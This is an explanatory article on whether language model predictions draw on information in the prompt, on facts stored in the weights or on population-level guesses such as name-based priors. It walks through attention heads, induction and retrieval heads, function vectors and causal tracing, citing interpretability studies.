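# Where language model predictions come from: prompt information, memorised regularities and population priors

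## Three places a prediction can come from

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeating that step. An answer can depend on what the user's text says, on something specific that the model learned in training (which may even be the test question it is being asked), or on what is usually true of similar people, words or answers. When these sources agree, a correct answer looks the same whichever of them produced it.

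*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset that separates recall from guessing. In a simple example, a model is given the words "Astrid Lindgren was born in" and continues with "Sweden". This is correct, but the model might have stored the children's author's birthplace, or it might have guessed from the Swedish sound of her name.

### From prompt to probability

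*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, describes the steps between a prompt and an answer. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words take one token each, while a surname like Lindgren may take several. The model then looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. From then on, each token has its own vector of numbers, called its hidden state, which changes as it passes through the network's layers.

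How it changes depends on the weights, which are numbers learned in training that stay fixed while the model runs. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Almost all current language models arrange their weights in a design called the transformer, a stack of a dozen to a hundred or so layers. Each layer has two main kinds of component.

An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. As Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* describes it, the head computes three vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the resulting scores into proportions α that add up to 1, and uses these to take a weighted sum of the values:

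$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Another weight matrix then transforms the sum, and the head adds the result to the current token's hidden state. In the Lindgren prompt, the model makes its prediction at the last token, "in". That word doesn't identify the person, so the information has to come from the tokens of her name, and attention is the only component of the transformer that can move information between tokens.

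An MLP layer (also called a feedforward layer) transforms each token's hidden state separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain why many researchers think of this as a kind of memory. The columns of the first matrix act as pattern detectors. When the hidden state matches a pattern, the layer adds the corresponding row of the second matrix to the hidden state. For example, a layer could detect the pattern "this is Astrid Lindgren" and add a row that represents "Swedish".

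After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by one more matrix and gets a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits u into probabilities:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{u_y}}{\sum_w e^{u_w}}$$

If "Sweden" has a logit 2 points above that of "Denmark", it is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. The program picks a token, usually one of the most probable, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

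Heads and MLP layers both add their output to the hidden state, so the logit for "Sweden" is, apart from a rescaling step, a sum with one contribution from each component, as Ferrando and colleagues show. But each component works on what earlier ones have written, so a late MLP layer may push up "Sweden" only because a head has just copied that word from an earlier sentence. The split between heads and MLP layers therefore doesn't match the split between prompt and memory.

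The weights get their values in two phases. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a large body of text, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. A biography that says Lindgren was born in Sweden teaches the model something about Lindgren, but the same adjustment can also tie Swedish-sounding names a little more closely to Sweden, and the words "was born in" to the names of countries. Post-training adjusts the weights further. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into training on instructions and good responses, training on people's preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

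Prompting does not change a model's weights. Examples in a prompt can still change the model's predictions, which researchers call in-context learning, but the effect ends with the conversation.

### What the answer depends on

*Prompt information* is whatever the text given to the model contains about the case at hand. If an article earlier in the prompt mentions Lindgren's Swedish birthplace, the model can take "Sweden" from it. Search results and documents that a developer inserts without the user seeing them also count.

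A *memorised regularity* is any association that training has fixed in the weights. It can be as broad as a rule of thumb or as narrow as a single passage. The kind that matters most here is the specific fact, such as that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden. Papers often call such facts parametric knowledge. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, defines this as knowledge a model acquires in training and encodes in its weights. A plainer name is "stored knowledge".

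A *population prior* is the distribution of answers that a model assigns to a whole class of cases before it uses the details of a particular one. At least two could apply to the Lindgren prompt. One covers people with Swedish-sounding names, most of whom were presumably born in Sweden. The other covers anyone whose name could come before "was born in". Saynova and colleagues give "London" as an example of this second kind of default, which a model may produce for "Adam Doe was born in" simply because the phrase and the city often occur together in training text. The default could be "Sweden", but only for a model trained on an unusual amount of Swedish biography.

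Strictly speaking, population priors are memorised regularities too, stored in the same weights as facts. So a stored fact and a prior differ in what the answer depends on, not in where the model keeps the information. If "Sweden" comes from the fact about Lindgren, a model trained on texts that placed her birth in Norway would have predicted "Norway". If it comes from the name, any Swedish-sounding name would have produced the same answer. If it comes from the default, the name makes no difference.

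Some predictions fit more than one of these categories. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) describes a system that guesses a person's nationality from their name. For an unknown Tanaka, it has a language model recall famous people called Tanaka and takes a vote among their nationalities. The system uses stored facts about individuals, but its guess is about a class, since any other Tanaka would get the same answer. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can also be hard to classify. It may first write that Lindgren was Swedish and then copy the country from its own notes, so the last step uses written text even though the information came from the weights.

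Different sources can also produce the same prediction. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), a model that has to name France's capital answers "Paris" whether the accompanying document supports the answer or is irrelevant.

### Splitting up the probability

One way to compare the sources is to show the model less of the prompt and see how far the probability of the answer falls. Let *y* be "Sweden" and *x* the full prompt, "Astrid Lindgren was born in". The *template* is the same sentence without the person, such as "She was born in". The *group cue* is a version that gives away only the kind of name, for instance by putting an invented Swedish name in place of Lindgren's. Then

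$$\log p(y|x) = \log p(y|\text{template}) + \log\frac{p(y|\text{group cue})}{p(y|\text{template})} + \log\frac{p(y|x)}{p(y|\text{group cue})}$$

Suppose the model gives "Sweden" a probability of 0.01 after the template, 0.50 after the invented Swedish name and 0.95 after Lindgren's own name. These figures are invented for illustration. In natural logarithms the equation reads

$$-0.05 = -4.61 + 3.91 + 0.64$$

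A Swedish-sounding name multiplies the probability by 50, and going from such a name to Lindgren herself multiplies it by only another 1.9. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model mostly guessed from the name.

That conclusion doesn't follow. The middle quantities in the equation cancel, so it holds for any prompt put in place of the group cue, even an unrelated one. It also compares the model's behaviour on three different prompts, which the model may handle in different ways. Given Lindgren's full name, it might retrieve her birthplace directly, without using how the name sounds. The 3.91 shows that the name's sound would have been enough to get most of the way to the answer, but not that the model used it. The checks by Saynova and colleagues have the same limit. They replace the name with "He" or "She" to look for a default, and they test for name cues with the prompt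 "[X] is a common name in the following country:". As they acknowledge, a positive result shows only that the model could have used the shortcut.

The shares also depend on the order of the cues. "The author of *Pippi Longstocking* was born in" picks out Lindgren without her name. Suppose (another invented figure) that the model gives "Sweden" a probability of 0.94 after this prompt. Going from the template to the description now adds 4.54, and adding her name at the end adds 0.01. The name's contribution has dropped from nearly all of the total to almost none, although the start and end points are the same as before. Neither order is the correct one. The two cues overlap, and the overlap is counted toward whichever cue comes first.

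The same problem arises with a document in the prompt. If the model already gives "Sweden" a probability of 0.95, an article stating Lindgren's birthplace can raise the log probability by at most about 0.05, even if the model then copies the answer from the article. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that more sophisticated existing techniques for tracing an answer to the prompt also fail when the prompt repeats what is in the weights.

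### A Swedish name and a Chilean birthplace

The sources lead to different predictions when a case breaks the usual pattern. For example, Ingrid Sandström is an invented person who was born in Chile to Swedish parents. The table gives the answers of four imaginary models, each relying on a single source. The last model has the Swedish default described above.

| What the model relies on | Astrid Lindgren | Ingrid Sandström, born in Chile | A man with a Korean name, born in South Korea |
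|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the prompt that gives the birthplace | Sweden | Chile | South Korea |
| A stored fact about the person | Sweden | Chile, if the model learned it | South Korea, if the model learned it |
| The sound of the name | Sweden | Sweden | South Korea |
| A default after "was born in" | Sweden | Sweden | Sweden |

Real models combine these sources. If Sandström is a private person, her birthplace probably never appeared in the training text, so even a model that recalled Lindgren's birthplace could not recall hers. If the prompt doesn't give her birthplace either, the model relies on its priors. With the invented figures above, it would give "Sweden" a probability of about 0.50, based only on her Swedish-sounding name.

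Older models offer real examples of the same failure. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) examined BERT, an early transformer from Google that fills in missing words. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it answered Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. As the paper points out, the wrong answer makes the correct one seem less impressive. BERT also assigned Spanish to Sylvia Lopez and Albanian to Orane Demazis, both French-speaking actors.

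Poerner and colleagues tested how much such shortcuts had helped by removing questions from a test of factual knowledge. The smaller version of BERT ranked the right answer first on 29.2% of the original questions. This fell to 22.3% when they removed questions whose answer appears in the subject's name (who makes the Apple Watch?), and to 20.2% when they also removed those where a person's name hints at the answer. Most of the fall came from the first, cruder shortcut, although the filter for people's names applied to only some types of question. The fall isn't a clean measure of guessing, because BERT may well have stored some of the facts behind the removed questions.

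The spread of a model's guesses can sometimes hint at where a prediction came from. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) lists the top five guesses from the larger version of BERT for the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, a native of Florence. They were Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna, with log-probabilities between −1.8 and −2.5. It looks as if the model inferred Italy from the name but had little information about the city. For the place where Adolphe Adam died, the model gave the correct answer, Paris, a much higher log-probability than London (−0.5 against −3.5). This could be a stored fact, or it could be a prior, because Paris is the obvious guess for anyone with a French-sounding name.

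Newer models guess better from names. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) found that large language models beat six specialised classifiers at predicting nationality from a name alone. When the language models were wrong, they tended to choose another country in the right region. But because of migration and international marriage, names and nationalities don't always match, and better guessing can't solve that for someone like Sandström. For someone like Lindgren, the better guess happens to be right, so a correct answer about her is even weaker evidence that the model has stored the fact.

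## How information in the prompt reaches the output

The name Ingrid Sandström doesn't suggest a Chilean birthplace, so a model has to get that information from the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains a short biography that mentions her Chilean birthplace, then several paragraphs about other people, and ends with "Sandström was born in". To predict "Chile", the model needs its attention heads to move information about her birthplace from the biography to the last token. Researchers understand some of these heads well, especially those that copy tokens.

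### Induction heads

Take the made-up sequence "zog fip lum tek zog", with each word as one token. The natural continuation is "fip", because "fip" came after "zog" the first time. A transformer can produce it with two attention heads in different layers, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explain:

1. In an early layer, a *previous-token head* passes information from each token to the one after it. The hidden state of "fip" now records that "zog" came before it.
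2. In a later layer, an *induction head* works on the second "zog". Its query matches the keys of tokens that come right after a "zog". Only "fip" does, so "fip" gets nearly all of the attention.
3. The induction head adds information about "fip" to the current hidden state, which raises the logit of "fip".

Without step 1, the induction head couldn't do this, because nothing in the hidden state of "fip" would connect it to "zog". The weights don't link the two words either. They only supply a general procedure for copying words from the prompt.

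Researchers find induction heads using text that a model can predict only by copying. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, give the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. A head's induction score is the average share of attention it places, at each repeated token, on whatever followed that token the first time. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, where a random head would get about 0.01. Switching off the top head damages copying, but switching off the MLP layer at the same depth damages it about as much or more, so the heads evidently depend on other components.

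Larger models have many induction heads, so removing one may have little visible effect. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted synthetic sequences no better than chance after all their induction heads were removed. A model with 3 billion parameters still beat chance, but did far worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

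### Retrieval heads

A question about a long document, such as "Where was Sandström born?", may not give the model a phrase to continue. Researchers study this with the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they hide a sentence (the needle) in a long, irrelevant text and ask the model about that sentence. *Retrieval heads* are the attention heads that copy the needle's words into the answer.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, set out the original scoring rule. A head counts as copying a token if, when the model writes that token, the head attends most strongly to the same token in the needle. With *a* for the needle's tokens and *g* for the tokens that head *h* copies, the score is

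$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap a|}{|a|}$$

A head that copies seven of a needle's ten tokens scores 0.7. Retrieval heads typically make up less than 5% of a model's heads, according to *DySCO* (2026).

This score is usually an average over many tests, so it hides changes in which heads copy from one token to the next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked which heads were copying at each token the model generated. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads were copying at an average step, but 238 different heads did so at least once. Of the heads copying at either of two neighbouring steps, only about 28% were copying at both.

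Lin and colleagues then tested whether the changing set mattered. At each step they ran the model once to see which heads were copying, discarded the resulting token, disabled those heads and ran the step again. Accuracy on the needle test collapsed, whereas disabling a similar number of heads from a fixed list of the best retrieval heads did much less damage. The difference is partly due to the design, since the changing set contains exactly the heads that were copying the right word at that moment. Still, the fixed heads were poor substitutes. As more of the active heads were disabled, accuracy fell from 100% to zero, even though several of the twenty best heads on the fixed list started copying in their place.

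The copying score also misses heads that help find the right passage without copying its words. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored heads by how much attention the question's tokens give to the relevant passage. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this measure were also in the top 32 by copying score. Disabling the question-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while disabling the copying heads hurt its performance much less.

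### Examples that set a task

Some information in a prompt indicates the task rather than providing text to copy. Given "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →", a capable model answers "Lima", which isn't in the prompt. The examples show that the task is to name the country's capital, and the answer comes from knowledge the model stored during training.

Inside the model, certain attention heads carry a representation of the task, called a *function vector*. Yin and Steinhardt describe how to find these heads. For a task such as naming capitals, they average each head's output over many prompts. They then shuffle the answers in the examples (France → Tokyo, Japan → Paris), so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task. Finally, they run the model on a shuffled prompt with one head's output replaced by its average from the intact prompts. The head's function-vector score is the resulting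 rise in the probability of the correct answer:

$$S(h) = p(\text{correct} \mid \text{shuffled prompt, } h \text{ replaced}) - p(\text{correct} \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

Because a head's average output is taken over prompts about many different countries, it adds something closer to "name the capital" than to a particular answer such as "Lima". The function vector for the task is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. When Yin and Steinhardt inserted this vector into runs on shuffled prompts, most models recovered most of their accuracy.

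Function vectors seem to matter most for tasks that rely on stored knowledge. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, compared tasks of this kind, such as naming capitals, with tasks that depend on a passage in the prompt, such as detecting hate speech. In models with about a billion parameters, function vectors had less effect on the passage-based tasks, and the most important heads mostly differed between the two kinds of task.

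### Which heads matter more

For several years, many researchers considered induction heads the main mechanism of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt tested this on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. Each prompt had ten examples of a task and a new case to solve. Across 19 tasks, they disabled between 1% and 20% of the attention heads by replacing their outputs with averages.

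Disabling function-vector heads hurt accuracy more than disabling induction heads, and the gap grew with model size. Disabling induction heads still did more harm than disabling random heads. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score had no heads in common, and in the other five they overlapped by 5% to 15%. But the two groups are related, because a head near the top for one score usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for the other.

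Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test, but left the top function-vector heads intact when they disabled induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still reduced accuracy severely.

The comparison is a little uneven. The function-vector score selects heads by their effect on tasks similar, but not identical, to those in the test, while the induction score measures only attention to random tokens, so one would expect the function-vector heads to matter more in the test. But this can't explain why the larger models did almost as well without their remaining induction heads as without random heads.

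Earlier work reached a different conclusion because it measured in-context learning differently. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which drew wide attention to induction heads, measured how much smaller a model's prediction error is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This measure shows how well a model uses earlier text to predict later text, but not whether it can solve a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt also tried it and found that, in models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads affected it more than function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models got larger.

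Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may help function-vector heads to form. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Some heads started out doing induction and later became function-vector heads, but none changed in the opposite direction. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also finds that function-vector heads emerge later than induction heads. A direct test would be to block induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still develop, but Yin and Steinhardt leave this to future work.

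### Counting within the prompt

The "zog" example had only one earlier occurrence to copy from, but real text can contain several with different continuations. In an article about California, "San" may come before "Francisco" in one sentence and "Diego" in the next, so the best prediction after "San" depends on how often each has occurred. Counts and frequencies that the model computes from the prompt are called *in-context statistics*.

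Suppose the prompt is the sequence A B A C A B B A, and the model has to predict the next letter. It could count how often each letter appears. It could look at what followed each earlier A, since the last letter is A. Or it could take the last two letters, B A, and look at what followed them earlier in the sequence.

| What the model counts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All letters so far | 4/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
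| Letters that followed an earlier A | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Letters that followed an earlier B A | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each count has a different favourite. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, give the general rule, which in words is

$$\hat{p}_k(i) = \frac{\text{times } i \text{ followed an earlier copy of the last } k-1 \text{ tokens}}{\text{times any token followed such a copy}}$$

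The table's rows show k = 1, 2 and 3. A longer match isn't always better. The prediction in the last row is based on a single earlier case, so it would be risky if the sequence were partly random.

A transformer can do the middle count with the same two heads that copy "fip", so it needs no separate counter. The previous-token head marks every letter that comes after an A. At the final A, the induction head's query matches all three marked letters (B, C and B) equally well, so each gets a third of the attention. The head's output is a weighted sum, so it contains B with a weight of 2/3 and C with a weight of 1/3, the same proportions as in the table.

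*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman et al., 2024) tracks how small transformers learn to estimate token probabilities from the prompt. Each training sequence was generated from its own randomly chosen set of probabilities for which token follows which, so the models couldn't memorise them and had to estimate them from each sequence. At first the models gave every token the same probability. They then learned to count single tokens and later, quite suddenly, pairs. The paper also reports evidence that learning to count single tokens may delay learning to count pairs.

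Varre and colleagues saw the same pattern in longer sequences, where each token depended on the three before it. The model's error stopped falling for long stretches, at about the levels expected from predictions based on single-token, pair and triple counts. Their explanation is that once a model makes the best possible predictions from, say, the current token alone, small changes to its weights bring almost no improvement on average, so training does little to make it look further back. Their proof covers a simplified two-layer transformer, in the limit of very long sequences and very large weights.

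### Recognising a task and learning a new one

A prompt might contain film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabelled review. The labelled examples can help in two ways. *Task recognition* means identifying the possible answers without using the pairing of reviews with labels. *Task learning* means learning that pairing from the examples. A model that has already learned to distinguish positive from negative reviews may need only task recognition. One theory treats task recognition as Bayesian inference about which task produced the examples.

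Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, identified separate attention heads for task recognition and task learning. Their main results come from Llama 3 8B on seven classification datasets, with eight examples per prompt. When they removed the top 3% of recognition heads, the share of answers that were one of the allowed labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still allowed labels. In the film example, the model would still answer "positive" or "negative", but often pick the wrong one.

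The induction heads in this experiment mostly overlapped with the recognition heads, and removing them did serious damage. Yang and colleagues report no attempt to spare heads that also carry function vectors, which may explain why their result seems to clash with Yin and Steinhardt's. Yin and Steinhardt also saw damage before they spared such heads.

Swapping the labels in a prompt's examples shows whether a model can learn a mapping that contradicts the usual one. Wang and colleagues consistently replaced the right label with a wrong one, so that, for example, every hateful text in the prompt was labelled "non-hate". All their models learned to follow the new labels to some extent, although recognising the usual task would have led them to the opposite answer.

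A model can also get the right answer from examples by copying the most similar one, without learning the rule. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a test in which copying and applying the rule give different answers. The prompt defines endings for made-up words, with "-or" meaning big, "-um" one and "-nak" many. It then gives "zud-or-um" as the form for "big one zud", and the model has to supply the form for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, eight clearly favoured the right form, six favoured the copied one and three were in between. Size didn't determine the result, as Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions.

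Their results for OLMo-2-7B, an open model with many saved training checkpoints, show that the change is slow. The experiment blocked attention to different parts of the prompt and measured how the model's preference shifted. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens into training, the correct cue, the word "many" in the question, came to matter more than the misleading "-um" in the example. But the model still did no better than chance on a four-way choice until around 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could not write the right form without being offered options until about 3.6 trillion.

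### Is it only recall?

A model that has seen millions of lists, tables and translations in training could appear to learn from a prompt when it is only recalling something similar. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Illusion or Algorithm?* with sequences of randomly chosen tokens, which are extremely unlikely to have appeared in any training text. A typical prompt contained a random sequence, some unrelated random tokens and then the start of the same sequence again. All Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters completed the repeated sequence correctly more than 90% of the time, and mostly more than 98%, which recall of particular passages can't explain.

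Other results fit less well with the idea that the models run a general copying algorithm. The models copied less accurately when the sequences contained rarer tokens. When Niu and colleagues inserted ten random tokens into the pattern, different ones each time it appeared, Pythia-12B's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 70.7%. In another task, the model had to work out from examples which of four words to repeat. It was correct 78% of the time when the target was the first word and 90% when it was the last, but only 22% and 30% for the two in the middle.

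Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but falls short of a symbolic algorithm, which would treat all tokens alike. The effect of rare tokens could also arise because models are trained on them less and so may represent them less distinctly. Even a perfectly general copying procedure would make mistakes if its inputs were hard to tell apart. The problem with the middle words is harder to explain this way, since the tokens there are no rarer than those at the ends.

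### Long prompts

The more attention a head gives to one token, the less it gives to the others. If the token with the answer has an attention score of 10 and 1,000 irrelevant tokens each have a score of 0, the answer token gets e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 1,000), or about 96% of the attention. If another token with a score of 10 is added, the answer token's share drops to about half.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested whether real models behave like this. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and later asked for the code. With neutral filler around the sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly at least 96% of the time, even in prompts of 32,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler was similar sentences about codes.

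Most of the harm came from sentences that gave the river itself a different code. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, five small models were right 97% to 100% of the time when there was no such sentence, and 25% to 52% of the time when there was at least one. Whether this is a failure of retrieval is debatable, because a human reader would also have to guess if a prompt gave the river several codes and didn't say which was correct.

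The amount of attention left on the original sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right code lost, while the logarithm of the prompt's length explained only 2% to 8%. This is a correlation, because Liu didn't change the attention to see whether the answers would change too.

Earlier work by Du and colleagues suggested that length alone lowers accuracy. They hid the filler from the model's attention but kept the gap it left in the position numbering, and accuracy still dropped. Liu got the same result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where 30,000 hidden tokens lowered two models' accuracy by between 11 and 18 percentage points. But on the code task, accuracy fell 46 points when 32,000 tokens of filler were hidden and didn't fall when the same filler was visible. The large gap in positions, which models don't encounter in training,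 may therefore cause much of the drop. Liu didn't test visible filler on MMLU beyond about 4,000 tokens, so length may still lower accuracy on tasks that take more reasoning than looking up a code.

### Examples that contradict one another

A single wrong example in a prompt can make a model much less accurate. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested four models on tasks that they could only do at chance level without examples, so a conflict with stored facts cannot explain the results. In one task, the model had to infer an arithmetic operation. If every example uses addition except one that uses multiplication, the model should treat the exception as a mistake. But one wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still dropped when seven correct examples surrounded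 the wrong one, and the size of the drop depended on where in the list the wrong example appeared.

When the bad example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer followed the bad example's operation 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama 3.2 3B. Using probes, Jiao and colleagues found traces of both operations in the early and middle layers. A clear preference for an answer formed only in the late layers.

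They then looked for the attention heads responsible. Some early and middle heads attended heavily to particular positions in the list and reacted strongly when the example there was wrong. Some late heads shifted their contribution towards the wrong operation. Disabling eight of the early and middle heads improved Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy by a relative 11%, while disabling random heads lowered it slightly. But in Qwen3-4B, disabling five, eight or ten heads of either type never improved accuracy by more than 2%, so much of the bad example's influence must reach the output by other routes.

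## How stored facts and associations are retrieved

If the prompt is only "Astrid Lindgren was born in", the country has to come from the model's weights. In 2022 and 2023, researchers produced a fairly detailed account of how models retrieve such facts. The account is still useful, but the researchers treated every correct answer as a recalled fact, and many of those answers could have been guesses.

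### Three steps to a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied two models that are now old, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Each prompt named a subject and a relation, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. Retrieval typically took three steps:

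1. Early MLP layers add attributes to the hidden state of the subject's last token. For Lindgren, this is the last piece of her surname, and the attributes might include "author" and "Sweden".
2. Information about the relation ("was born in") reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the last token use the relation to find the matching attribute in the subject's hidden state, and copy it.

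To see which attributes a hidden state contains, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the matrix that normally turns the last layer's output into logits. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's highest-scoring words included "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

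To study the other two steps, they stopped the last token from attending to parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, and did so at earlier layers, so information about the relation seems to reach the last token before information about the subject. For 68% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, the answer ranked first in at least one attention layer's update to the last token. It had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so the attention heads weren't just copying the subject's most prominent attribute.

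Attention heads may themselves store some of the facts. In 30% of these cases for GPT-2 XL and 39% for GPT-J, the weights of a single head linked the subject's name to the answer.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) adds that several kinds of head contribute to the answer. Given a name followed by "plays the sport of", *subject heads* attend to the name and promote attributes of the athlete. *Relation heads* attend to the rest of the prompt and promote many sports. *Mixed heads* do both. The contributions add up, so the correct sport can score highest because it gets support from both the name and the rest of the prompt. Heads can also promote attributes that are irrelevant to the question. A pure relation head's contribution shouldn't depend much on who the athlete is, so it looks much like a population prior.

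### Causal tracing

The idea that MLP layers in the middle of the network store facts comes largely from an experiment called causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It is a form of patching, in which researchers replace a hidden state with one from another run of the model. Causal tracing uses three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its hidden states.
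2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model now usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one hidden state from the clean run.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored state must have carried something that the prediction needs. The size of the recovery is the state's *indirect effect*:

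$$\text{IE} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one state restored}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability GPT-2 XL gave to the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs had a much larger effect than restoring attention outputs (up to 6.6 points against 1.6).

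Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers store facts about the subject. They tested this by changing the weights of a single MLP layer so that the model would, for example, place the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard set of such edits, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This result is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it appears because, as Geva and colleagues point out, Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that editing weights outside the layers where tracing locates a fact can also change it.

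### Sorting the correct answers

Both groups analysed only prompts that the model completed correctly. Saynova and colleagues argue that this combines several processes. Their method, PRISM, uses three criteria to build a separate dataset for each process.

The first is whether the model is completing a fact at all. The prompt must give a subject and a relation, and the prediction must be of the right type, such as a place after "was born in". The second is confidence. A prediction counts as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the prompt, and as a guess if it turns up for only one. The third is whether the model could be using a heuristic, a shallow cue such as the sound of a name. Here PRISM uses the checks for name cues and defaults described earlier, and also looks for answers that overlap with the subject's name. The criteria give four scenarios,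 shown here with predictions from GPT-2 XL:

| Scenario | Completes a fact | Confident | Free of heuristics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | No | – | – | "Benjamin later joined a number of" → "other" |
| Guesswork | Yes | No | – | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (in fact Berlin) |
| Heuristics recall | Yes | Yes | No | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" |
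| Exact fact recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Palermo is the capital of" → "Sicily" |

For exact recall, the answer must also be correct and the subject must be fairly well known, as measured by Wikipedia page views in 2019.

Saynova and colleagues wanted examples of a model using heuristics when recall was impossible, so they took invented names, such as Hirashima Hideyoshi, from an online generator and checked that none matched an entry in Wikidata, a large public database of facts. For most questions about people, they used 1,000 fantasy names and 200 each of German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese names. GPT-2 XL predicted that Balo Windhair was Canadian, apparently by default, and that Olre Hellspirit came from "Hell".

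The filters miss some shortcuts. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects even though no filter could explain them, and PRISM leaves these predictions out. In one, the model gave Nina Schopenhauer's field as philosophy. It seems to have applied a stored fact about Arthur Schopenhauer to someone with the same surname, so the prediction is partly recall and partly heuristic.

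Saynova and colleagues also re-examined the 1,209 correct completions that earlier studies of GPT-2 XL had relied on. They classed 510 as likely to rest on heuristics: 335 because of the prompt's wording, 155 because of the subject's name and 20 because of both. One prompt, for example, ended with "professionally plays the sport of ice", so the model could answer "hockey" without knowing anything about the player. The classification shows that a shortcut was available in these cases, but doesn't prove that the model used it. Another 193 or so completions passed the filters but had subjects that were probably too obscure for the model to have memorised. That left about 478 likely cases of exact recall, or 40% of the total.

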